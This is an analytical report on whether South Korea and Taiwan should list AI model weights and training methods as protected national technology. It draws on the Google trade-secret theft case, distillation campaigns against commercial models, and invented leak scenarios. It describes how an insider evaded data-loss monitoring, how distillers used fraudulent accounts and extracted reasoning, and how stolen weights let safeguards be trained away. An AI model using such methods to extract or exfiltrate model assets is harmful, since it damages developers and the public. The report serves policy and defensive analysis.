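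South Korean officials increasingly describe AI models as a security matter, but mostly as a reason to spend more on them. Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026) reports that Ryu Je-myeong, a vice minister of science, said in August 2026 that leading countries were starting to treat AI models as national security assets. He was arguing for a larger effort to build a top model, not for adding AI models to the industry ministry's list.

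One good reason to hesitate before listing AI models is that South Korea's list also restricts the owner. In March 2025 the South Korean chip designer FuriosaAI turned down a US$800 million takeover offer from Meta. If the list had covered FuriosaAI's processors, the minister could have blocked the sale even if the founders had wanted it. Investors who expect such a veto will pay less for a share in a young company.

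An AI entry would also be difficult to word. The July 2024 revision made 24 entries more specific, mostly with technical thresholds. One now covers flash memory with 64 or more layers, and another covers battery cathodes with more than 80 percent nickel. No measure of AI stays meaningful for as long as these do. An entry for models with more than 100 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) would cover many models that anyone can download and miss a smaller model that performed better.

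South Korea also has less of a lead to protect in AI models than in memory chips. In August 2026, the best model in its state-backed development project scored 47 on an index of model ability, while the leading American models scored between 61 and 63. A foreign developer that stole the South Korean model would have gained little it could not get elsewhere. The case for listing may be stronger for specialised AI, such as software that controls a chip factory, because South Korean companies have data in such areas that few others have.

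### Three South Korean labels

South Korea has designated AI as a "national strategic technology," a label easily confused with two other official labels that sound almost the same.

| Label | Law | AI | Prison for leaking it abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| National core technology | Industrial Technology Protection Act | Not among the 13 fields in July 2024 | At least 3 years |
| National high-tech strategic technology | Strategic industries law, in force since August 2022 | Not among the first fields (chips, displays, batteries and biotechnology) | At least 5 years, as enacted |
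| National strategic technology | Special Act on Fostering National Strategic Technologies | One of 12 fields in May 2025 | None that comes with the label |

The first two labels carry criminal penalties. The strategic industries law sets the higher minimum penalty and also provides subsidies and faster permits for factories.

The third label, which does include AI, belongs to the science ministry and mainly guides research spending. Financial News' *Ministry of Science and ICT to Refine '12 National Strategic Technologies'* (2025) lists the 12 fields the label covered in May 2025, which the ministry divided into 50 narrower technologies. A company can ask the ministry to confirm that its technology qualifies. Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Science and ICT Confirms 'AI Heart Disease Diagnosis Technology'* (2025) reports that the ministry approved only two of 25 applications in the round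 that ended in October 2025. One was for software that diagnoses heart disease, which the ministry confirmed under biotechnology rather than AI. Its maker gained easier access to state-backed finance and a better chance of employing young men who work there instead of doing military service.

In June 2026 South Korea's science ministry regrouped 513 technologies from four laws into 55 strategic technologies in ten sectors, so that all ministries could use the same system. Korea Economic Daily's *South Korea Recasts Strategic Technology Priorities* reports that major projects in these technologies will get priority for research funding and that companies will have to contribute less of their own money. The new list could add to the confusion, but it does not make AI a national core technology.

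An AI technology that is not on the national core list may still get the act's lighter protection for ordinary "industrial technology" if another official notice or certificate covers it. Protection can then depend heavily on the wording of the notice, as in the dispute over "fresh water".

### State-funded models that anyone can download

South Korea is subsidizing companies to develop AI models and has encouraged them to give the results away. Its Independent AI Foundation Model project lends computing power to competing teams that build large general-purpose models. On 18 August 2026 the science ministry chose Upstage, SK Telecom and LG AI Research for the third round. It will select two finalists in February 2027, according to 이 (2026), in *[일문일답] 독파모 끝까지 간다…"프론티어 AI 사업 별도 추진*.

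The ministry has said little in public about how the teams must guard their work. In the second round, benchmark tests counted for 40 points, expert judgments for 35 and users' opinions for 25, with no separate score for security. The funding agreements may contain security duties that the ministry has not announced.

Around the start of 2026, all three remaining teams published the weights of their first project models online. This suits the project's aim of getting South Korean companies to use South Korean models, since a factory owner can download one and adapt it without asking the developer.

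Published weights cannot be a trade secret, because anyone can obtain them. The developer can still attach a licence that forbids certain uses, and can sue a user who breaks it. But a licence does not make the weights secret again, and a foreign company that downloads them has not stolen anything.

The developer can still keep secret exactly which texts it collected, how it cleaned them, and which experiments failed, because the weights do not reveal these details. Later versions also remain secret until the developer releases them. Money Today reports that SK Telecom has also supplied its A.X K1 model for defence use. If it trained a version on military data, that version's weights could be a trade secret even though the original weights are public.

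Listing such models could put two government policies in conflict. Putting the weights on a website open to foreign users would presumably count as an export of state-funded technology, so one ministry might have to approve each release that another ministry had paid for.

The question will matter more if the models improve. The government wants to start a separate "frontier AI" project with about 4.7 trillion won (roughly US$3.5 billion) of public money and a similar amount from private investors. The goal is to overtake the open models of Chinese developers such as Moonshot and Alibaba, according to *독파모, '프런티어 AI·산업 확산' 투트랙 재편…중국 넘는다* (박, 2026). In October Ryu answered questions about who would invest and which companies could take part, but did not say whether they would publish the weights. Private investors may well object to publication, since a company would struggle to charge much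 for a model that competitors can run for free.

### Nearby cases in South Korea and Taiwan

No well-known conviction in either country concerns the theft of an AI model's weights or training method. The closest South Korean case involved lidar, the laser sensors that self-driving cars use to measure distance. A KAIST professor passed lidar research to a Chinese university while taking part in a Chinese recruitment programme for scientists. In May 2024 the Supreme Court upheld his two-year prison sentence.

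Taiwan's best-known AI prosecution involves goods rather than secrets. In August 2026, prosecutors charged nine people with illegally exporting AI servers to China, according to the Associated Press article *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026).

### How Linwei Ding took Google's secrets

Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on the data centres where it trains AI models. Training a large model takes thousands of chips working together, and much of the difficulty is in connecting them and dividing the work. The stolen documents described Google's own AI chips, its systems built around graphics processors, its network cards, and the software that combines thousands of chips into one supercomputer, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. They did not include model weights, and a company would still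 have needed chips, data and a capable research team to use the documents.

Ding copied text and screenshots from Google's internal website into the notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to his personal Google account. He made the first upload in May 2022, the same month he had a video call with the chairman of Rongshu, a Beijing start-up that soon offered to make him chief technology officer. By December 2023 he had uploaded more than 14,000 pages. Prosecutors said about 2,400 of them, in 105 documents, contained trade secrets.

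The Wire China's report on the trial describes an exchange from August 2022 in which the chairman asked Ding to tell the company's engineers about Google's internal library, and asked whether any confidentiality rules applied. Ding replied that they applied to the documents, but not to knowledge after someone had left the job. His answer was a decent rough summary of trade secret law, but he still worked at Google and was copying the documents.

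He left Rongshu in April 2023 and founded his own company, Zhisuan, with support from the Beijing investment firm MiraclePlus. At an investor event that November, he proposed in one of his slides to "replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform.

### How Google found out

Google's security staff noticed in early December 2023 that Ding had moved 66 files to his personal account. An investigator questioned him by video on 8 December. Ding, who was in China at the time, denied having another job. He signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential files, and the investigator closed the case.

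Ding resigned on 26 December. Two or three days later, someone outside Google told the company about his presentation in Beijing, and it cut off his access within about an hour. Google went to the FBI on 5 January 2024. Agents searched his home the next day, one day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket. Google's own inquiry had found only a small part of the theft, and the company had already closed it when the tip arrived, so The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* gives Google too much credit by saying it detected the theft.

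The company's logs recorded about three trillion items of employee activity a day, including six million uploads and downloads. But its software for detecting suspicious uploads relied partly on details such as a document's author and original folder, which Ding's copying removed. Park's handwritten notes on Samsung's process and Chen Li-ming's photographs of TSMC's screens similarly got around the usual checks on file transfers.

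Google also failed to notice that Ding's badge was being scanned at the office while his laptop was connecting from China. He had given the badge to an intern to scan. Fortune's *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese firms* (2024) reports that Google checked its surveillance footage only after learning of the presentation.

Google kept its legal protection despite these failures. The US Department of Justice's 2024 indictment lists Google's guards, cameras, restricted floors, two-factor logins and monitoring of file transfers. The law requires reasonable measures, and a jury can find that a company took them even if they failed to stop the thief.

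### Why the espionage convictions fell

Prosecutors charged Ding in March 2024 with four counts of trade secret theft. In February 2025 they expanded the case to seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage. Under American law, economic espionage requires that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body it controls. Ding's lawyers said he had taken personal notes to remember his work, and there was no evidence he had sent them to anyone. An expert witness for the defence thought it very implausible that anyone could rebuild Google's system from the 105 documents. On 29 January 2026, after an 11-day trial, the jury took less than three hours to convict him on all 14 counts.

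On 20 August 2026 Judge Vince Chhabria threw out Ding's seven espionage convictions and upheld his seven theft convictions. According to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), he found too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government.

The prosecution did have some evidence of this. In late 2023 Ding applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai and wrote that he would help China reach an international level in computing power. He also sought business from state-controlled organisations. But he was dealing mainly with a private start-up between May 2022 and April 2023, when he uploaded the documents that prosecutors called trade secrets. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports that the judge found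 no proof of the necessary knowledge or intent "during the relevant period", so the timing probably mattered.

The ruling seems sensible, because almost any Chinese AI company could mention national policy in a pitch to investors or apply for a local grant. If that were enough to prove espionage, the offence would cover nearly every theft by someone planning a business in China, even though it requires a link to the state.

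### The sentence and the sanctions

On 1 September 2026 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Each theft count carried a maximum of ten years in prison. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports that Ding must also pay nearly US$190,000 in restitution and a US$2,500 fine, but Business Today reports the fine as US$25,000.

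The odd length may have to do with immigration law, under which a theft sentence of a full year can make deportation much harder to avoid. The judge had also called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" in his August ruling, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. The sentence is still short compared with the 18 months given to the SK hynix employee who put chip secrets in a résumé and the ten years given to Chen Li-ming. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding was appealing his conviction in October.

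The case took nearly 25 months from Google's report to the FBI until the verdict. The Tokyo Electron case in Taiwan, where most of the defendants confessed, took less than ten months. In both cases, the thefts had gone on for well over a year before the company went to the authorities.

On 19 October 2026 the US government imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus, two of its funds and a related partnership. It used a January 2023 law aimed at foreigners who take part in or benefit from major thefts of American trade secrets. Americans may no longer invest in the five entities or buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The sanctions do not freeze the entities' assets.

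They reached organisations that the criminal case had not touched, and the government did not have to prove anything to a jury first. The drawback is that MiraclePlus, one of those included, had no trial in which to answer the charge that it was careless about where Ding's technology came from. That charge may be true, but prosecutors themselves had told the jury that Ding deceived the firm, using a false email account in the name of a Google vice president to give himself a reference.

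### A civil suit between AI developers

A company that wants to stop a leak quickly can go to civil court. On 28 August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued its former engineer Xuechen Li, accusing him of copying secrets about its Grok model before accepting a job at OpenAI. Within about a week a federal judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI. Such an order can keep the information from spreading while the court examines the evidence, but it cannot punish anyone for the copying.

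xAI had more trouble with the new employer. In September 2025 it sued OpenAI, which it accused of hiring xAI staff to obtain its secrets. The judge dismissed that complaint in February 2026, with permission to file an improved version, because it described what the departing employees had done but no misconduct by OpenAI itself. Under American law, hiring someone who has taken secrets is not enough to make a company liable. The former employer also has to show that the company encouraged the theft or knowingly acquired or used what the employee brought.

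## How a leak from an AI developer would fare under each law

The three cases in this section are invented. In each, the victim is a company that trains large AI models and has identical offices in Seoul and Taipei, so both laws can be applied to the same facts. The cases also take place in a world where both governments listed the weights and training methods of such models a year before the theft, though neither is known to have done so.

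In the first case, a researcher photographs notes on training methods and joins a private AI company in California. In the second, an engineer copies the weights of an unreleased model and keeps them at home. In the third, a group working for a foreign state breaks into the developer's network and takes the weights. In a variant of the third case, a foreign company trains its own model on answers from the developer's model, which is called distillation and requires no break-in.

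| Invented case | Likeliest charge in South Korea | Likeliest charge in Taiwan |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher takes training methods to California | Leak of national core technology abroad, at least 3 years | Extraterritorial use, 3–10 years |
| Engineer keeps weights at home | Leak without knowledge of use abroad, up to 10 years | Ordinary trade secret theft, up to 5 years |
| State-backed group takes weights by intrusion | Leak of national core technology abroad, at least 3 years | Economic espionage, 5–12 years |
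| Foreign company distils the model | Probably none under the act | Probably none under the act |

### A researcher photographs training methods

Over six weeks, the researcher photographs 200 pages on her screen. The pages describe the proportions of code, books and web text in the training data, the order in which the model was trained on them, and 60 failed experiments.

In Seoul, the prosecutor has to show that these pages contain a technology on the national core technology list. The developer would probably have an official ruling on that from before the theft. Since July 2025, the ministry has been able to order a company that may hold a national core technology to apply for a ruling within 30 days, and confirmed holders must register, according to Chambers' *Amendments to Act on Prevention of Divulgence and Protection of Industrial Technology*. The court could still disagree with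 the ruling, but the prosecutor would not have to show that the methods qualified as trade secrets.

The forbidden act is also easy to prove. The 2025 amendment made it an offence for people with contractual access to take industrial technology out of its designated place without permission. It also removed the requirement that employees who leak in breach of a duty of confidence know of a resulting gain or harm. For the heavier penalty, the prosecutor must still show that the researcher knew the technology would be used abroad. If she took the photographs in March and the Californian company first wrote to her in May, she could say that she had expected to stay in Seoul. That defence covers the copying but not her later use of the photographs in her new job, which she would know was abroad.

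In Taipei the prosecutor must also prove that a trade secret exists, and the defence will cite published papers on similar methods. Two rulings in the Taiwanese Intellectual Property Office's *營業秘密精選判決彙編* (2026), a digest of cases from 2025, suggest that it matters how precisely the secret is defined. In one, the court found no secret because the company had not specified which of its cutting-tool test data outsiders could not easily obtain. In the other, the court protected the tolerances that a maker of probe cards, which are used to test chips, had worked out from its own experience. The AI developer should therefore claim the exact data proportions and the 60 failed experiments rather than "our training method".

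In Taiwan, photographing a screen was enough to convict Chen Li-ming, and the job in California suggests that the researcher meant to use the secrets abroad. An economic espionage charge would not apply because her employer there is private and acts for no state. The law professor Chang Chung-hsin (2026) points out in *台積電洩密案之營業秘密保護討論* that the two prominent TSMC cases of 2025 also involved companies from friendly countries, a Japanese partner and an American competitor.

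If the new employer were a Chinese company with money from a city government, the prosecutor could try to prove economic espionage. Liu Yi-chun warned in *營業秘密之保護與經濟間諜之研究* (2022), a report on her year of research at Duke University, that the burden of proving a foreign power's involvement would be high. The espionage charges against Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer, have since failed, which supports her warning.

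Both countries have jurisdiction because the researcher took the photographs there, but she now lives in California. South Korea has an extradition treaty with the United States, but Taiwan does not. The developer's logs show which pages she opened, but the rest of the evidence is abroad. The photographs are on her phone, and only her new employer's records would show whether it used the methods. The charge is sound in both countries, but a trial may depend on whether she returns.

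### An engineer copies the weights

A model with 500 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a drive the size of a matchbox. The engineer has permission to run the model but not to copy it. He copies it to such a drive over a weekend and puts the drive in a drawer at home. He has no foreign contacts, and later says he wanted to study the model.

Weights are easier to prove secret than methods because they aren't printed in papers. Tishler (2026), in *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, writes that weights easily meet the American conditions for a trade secret, which resemble Taiwan's. Stolen weights are also easier to identify. The 98.2 percent match in the CXMT case could be argued to reflect what two chip makers would have in common anyway, but two developers would not independently produce a terabyte of identical weights. The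 comparison becomes harder if the thief trains the model further before investigators find it.

A prosecution under South Korean law would succeed because the engineer took a listed technology out of its designated place. But he did not know of any use abroad, so the three-year minimum sentence would not apply.

In Taiwan the listing makes no difference. Neither new offence applies, because the engineer is not acting for a foreign state and does not intend to use the weights abroad. The prosecutor must instead use the Trade Secrets Act, which requires a complaint from the developer and proof of an illicit gain or an intent to harm. In *刑事判決 113年度刑營訴字第14號*, the Intellectual Property and Commercial Court (智慧財產及商業法院) convicted a project manager of seeking an illicit gain after he copied a company's battery formulas and production plans to build up material for his future career. He admitted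 the charge and received an eight-month sentence, suspended for three years.

An engineer who copied a model worth a billion dollars could receive a similar sentence, because the National Security Act depends on whom he is acting for or where he intends to use the secret. If investigators found a message offering the file to a buyer in Singapore, the minimum in both countries would be three years, even if he had never sent the file. But he might not write that message until months after the copying, and he could send the file to Singapore the same afternoon he wrote it.

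### A foreign group takes the weights from outside

If the intruders get in through a supplier's account and send the weights to servers abroad, most elements are easy to establish, because both laws cover theft and other improper means, and the intruders obviously know that someone will use the weights abroad.

Both countries' general criminal law covers crimes whose results occur at home, so jurisdiction is not the main obstacle. Article 4 of Taiwan's National Security Act also extends the protection of national security to cyberspace within Taiwan's territory. The Taipei Times reported in 2023 that prosecutors would also be able to charge violations committed abroad. But the act expressly covers violations abroad only for people who break secrecy orders during an investigation, so prosecutors would have to rely on the general rules to charge a theft committed abroad.

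The case fails in practice because there is probably nobody to put on trial. In Taiwan, a charge of economic espionage would also require evidence connecting the group to a foreign state, which may come from intelligence sources that the government does not want to reveal in court. Without that evidence, prosecutors could still charge the group with extraterritorial use. South Korea's Industrial Technology Protection Act does not require prosecutors to show a connection to a foreign state.

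The laws have more effect on domestic recipients of the stolen weights. Taiwan punishes them only if they know of the theft, but South Korea also punishes gross negligence, with up to three years in prison. Tishler raises a related problem under American law, in which a start-up builds a product on a public model without knowing that the model's maker broke another developer's terms. In South Korea, a start-up that downloads a suspiciously good model from an unknown foreign laboratory could face more legal risk than the laboratory.

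### A foreign company imitates the model

Distilling a model requires many of its answers but no access to its weights. According to *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026), Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, reported in February 2026 that three Chinese companies had made more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy customer could easily match.

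If a foreign company did this to the invented developer, a case under either law would probably fail at the first element, because the governments listed weights and training methods and the company obtained neither. A South Korean prosecutor could argue that the model's abilities reveal the listed technology and that false accounts are a form of deception, but South Korean courts have to read criminal provisions strictly. South Korean officials also seem to doubt that current law is enough. The patent office set up a committee on unfair competition in response to disputes that are hard to address under existing law, and Asia IP's *South Korea launches unfair competition committee to manage IP disputes* lists unauthorised distillation among the concerns. LG AI Research, one of the state-backed South Korean developers, says that reusing model outputs as training data is common practice.

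In Taiwan the prosecutor would also have to show that the answers revealed a secret, even though any customer can ask for them. Chambers' *Trends and Developments* reports a 2021 ruling by Taiwan's Supreme Court that reverse engineering, or studying a product to learn how it works, is not in itself an improper way to obtain a secret. It becomes improper if it involves an illegal act such as stealing a prototype. The legal scholar Liu Pang-yang, in *侵害營業秘密罪與不正方法*, accepts that reverse engineering can also be a defence against the claim that the information was secret.

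The prosecutor's best argument would be the scale of the copying. Tishler compares distillation to an American case in which a bot collected more than 43 million insurance quotes from a public website in four days. In 2020 an appeals court held that collecting the quotes this way could be improper, even though anyone could look up a single quote. Sokhansanj thinks the comparison fails because that case involved a proprietary database and allegations of copied software.

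Sokhansanj seems to be right about ordinary answers. However, he also wrote in July 2026 that there was no evidence of distillers obtaining the full reasoning that developers keep private. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), published two months later, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI listed the extraction of "chain-of-thought" reasoning, which a model writes out before its answer, as one of the distillers' tactics. A claim of secrecy would be stronger if that reasoning was hidden from ordinary customers.

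The agencies named six Chinese companies and said that the Chinese government was probably aware of what they were doing. Awareness alone would not be enough to establish the espionage offence in South Korea or Taiwan.

A developer would also have to prove how a company used the answers. Tishler notes that a company accused of distillation can say it used them only to check its own model, which, like distillation, involves large numbers of structured requests. It would be easier to prove that the company used false credentials to get around a block. Sokhansanj recommends that American prosecutors focus on this conduct, which may break computer crime law regardless of the answers' value.

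### How AI secrets differ from chip secrets

CXMT took about seven years to mass-produce chips with Samsung's recipe, but a thief with a model's weights and enough suitable processors can run the model as soon as the copy is complete. Slowing the copying can therefore matter more than punishing the thief. Anthropic said in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that its stricter security included limiting the flow of data out of the systems that hold its weights. A terabyte leaves in less than three hours at 100 megabytes a second. Limiting the rate to one megabyte a second extends that to almost 12 days, which gives security staff time to notice.

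Weights alone do not give a company the skill to build the next model. Sokhansanj points out that DeepSeek is among China's strongest developers, even though Anthropic attributed only 150,000 of the exchanges to it and 13 million to MiniMax. This suggests that AI companies, like chip makers, depend heavily on experienced staff. The NSA, CISA and FBI disagree and call distillation the core of the Chinese companies' strategy.

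Neither side has settled the matter. Anthropic could count only exchanges with Claude, so DeepSeek may have used other models much more. But the agencies' account also has a problem with dates. They write that DeepSeek distilled American models, including GPT-5, to train its V3 and R1 models, and that R1 came out in early 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, so GPT-5 can have helped only with later versions.

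AI secrets also lose their commercial value faster. The agencies report that the Chinese company StepFun distilled GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 between late 2025 and early 2026. By the middle of 2026 another company, Z.AI, was using GPT-5.5. Rivals evidently want the newest model. Even the fast Tokyo Electron case took more than nine months from complaint to verdict, and in a similar case over stolen weights, the developer might have replaced the model several times by then. The danger of misuse outlasts the commercial value, because someone who holds the weights can train away the model's safeguards and the developer cannot switch off the copy.

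A list that names techniques would be hard to keep up to date. For example, "distillation" traditionally meant training a small model on the probabilities that a larger one gives to each possible output, according to Sokhansanj. It now also covers training on written answers and using a strong model to judge a weaker one's work. A list entry based on the old meaning would miss much of what companies do today.

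South Korea's July 2024 revision expanded its list from 75 technologies, by asialaw's count, to 76, and Taiwan's two expansions of its list were more than a year apart. Taiwan's listing regulations require an office to follow technical developments continuously, so the government could notice a change well before the review council votes on it. Broadly worded entries would stay current longer, but they would make it harder for researchers to know what they may discuss.

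Developers also publish more than chip makers do, and each publication reduces what they can later claim as secret. Sokhansanj notes that the leading AI companies have benefited from published research and open-source software. Even DeepSeek, which the American agencies accuse of hiding where its data came from, published the technical report that those agencies cite for its training costs.

The AI industry depends on foreign staff too. The Carnegie Endowment, in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (2025), followed 100 leading Chinese researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 still did. A chip law written mainly to stop nationals from leaving suits the AI industry poorly because the industry needs foreign researchers to stay.

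### The case for designating AI

A developer bears only part of the loss when its weights leak. If criminals use a stolen model to attack hospitals, the harm falls on the hospitals and their patients. A company racing its competitors therefore has reason to spend less on security than the public would want, but a core technology law can require it to spend more. South Korea's act already does this through its duties on access, staff and reporting.

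These duties match much of the advice from security researchers. In the RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights*, Sella Nevo and colleagues (2024) recommended keeping copies of the weights on a few controlled systems and giving fewer people access. Such limits also help against careless insiders. In *淺談 AI發展浪潮下企業營業秘密保護因應對策*, Wei Tzu-kuan (2025) mentions March 2023 reports that Samsung employees had uploaded confidential software code to ChatGPT while trying to improve it. An espionage law would not have deterred these employees, because they were trying to do their jobs.

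South Korea's penalties for negligent companies are still very low, however. A holder that ignores an order to apply for a ruling, or fails to register, risks a penalty of at most 10 million won (about US$6,800). Even without listing any technology, a government could also require developers to guard their weights, for example as a condition of public funding or in an AI safety law.

The second attraction is help from intelligence agencies. Nevo and colleagues concluded that protection against the most capable states would probably need help from the national security community. A developer that monitors its own network for unusual traffic still cannot see a foreign agency choosing its targets. South Korea's act requires the intelligence service and the ministry to investigate and take other necessary measures when a holder reports a leak and asks for help.

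American agencies are already helping developers without such a list. The September 2026 advisory recommends that companies look for suspicious patterns of use, subtly change the answers they give suspected distillers, and share intelligence with each other. Sharing seems the most useful, since an account that looks ordinary to one company may be part of a pattern across several. Changing answers is riskier, because a company that mistakes an honest researcher for a distiller would give them bad results without warning. Sokhansanj also supports sharing, and suggests guidance on competition law so that rivals can take part safely.

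Supporters can also point out that Taiwan's shorter route through the courts helped to finish the Tokyo Electron case quickly. A fast trial would not preserve a developer's lead of only months, but it could stop the same people from stealing the next model. Speed helps least against remote intruders, whom neither country can easily arrest.

### The case against

Designation could keep information about dangerous systems from the public. In a similar dispute in 2018, South Korea's industry ministry decided that workplace safety reports from Samsung's chip factories contained national core technology. Sick former workers and their families had wanted such reports as evidence that factory chemicals had caused the illnesses.

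The 2019 amendment added Article 9-2, which bars state bodies from disclosing information on national core technology unless disclosure is unlikely to harm security or the economy. In CSET's translation, a body using this exception must ask interested parties for their opinions, obtain the industry minister's consent and refer the matter to the Industrial Technology Protection Committee. A public institute that found a dangerous flaw in a listed AI model might have to follow these steps, including consulting the developer as an interested party, before warning anyone outside government.

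Researchers inside the company would face a greater personal risk. Suppose an engineer believes that her employer is hiding alarming test results and sends internal documents about a listed model to a safety researcher in London. She wants no money and may think that disclosure will help the company. Since July 2025, neither motive has been a clear defence in South Korea, and a prosecutor could argue that she knew someone would use the technology abroad. The January 2023 act offers rewards and protection to people who report that technology has leaked abroad, but nothing comparable to people who report dangers inside a company.

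A supporter could answer that the list should cover weights and training code but not test results, and that the law should protect reports to a safety regulator. Those exceptions would solve much of the problem if the legislature adopted them together with the listing. They would help less if the regulator ignored the report, because the engineer would then have to stay silent or risk prison.

The risk that Yoon & Yang see in routine reports to a foreign head office also applies to researchers who work with colleagues abroad. A Chinese scientist choosing between Seoul and Toronto may prefer the country where it is less risky to email a former classmate. But according to Shin & Kim, support for South Korea's separate category of "advanced technology" includes work visas for foreign employees. A government that listed AI could offer the same visas, though they would not remove the legal risk.

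The owner would also lose some control. Since July 2025, the South Korean ministry has been able to order a company to undo an unapproved foreign takeover without first asking for an intelligence investigation, and to charge up to 10 million won for each day the company disobeys. These powers could cost an AI start-up that needs foreign investors more than a theft would. Taiwan's National Security Act has a list of core technologies without such a veto, although a government that has a list can add a veto later.

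Taiwan once introduced trade secret protection more gradually. Chang Chung-hsin (2023), in *保護？還是管制？在國家安全法新增經濟間諜罪之後*, writes that the Trade Secrets Act of 1996 contained no criminal penalties, mainly because its drafters feared they would shock domestic industry too much. Taiwan added them in 2013. An AI law could similarly start with duties to secure the weights and add longer prison terms later. But criminal penalties would not apply to thefts committed before they took effect, and copies stolen in those years could remain in use.
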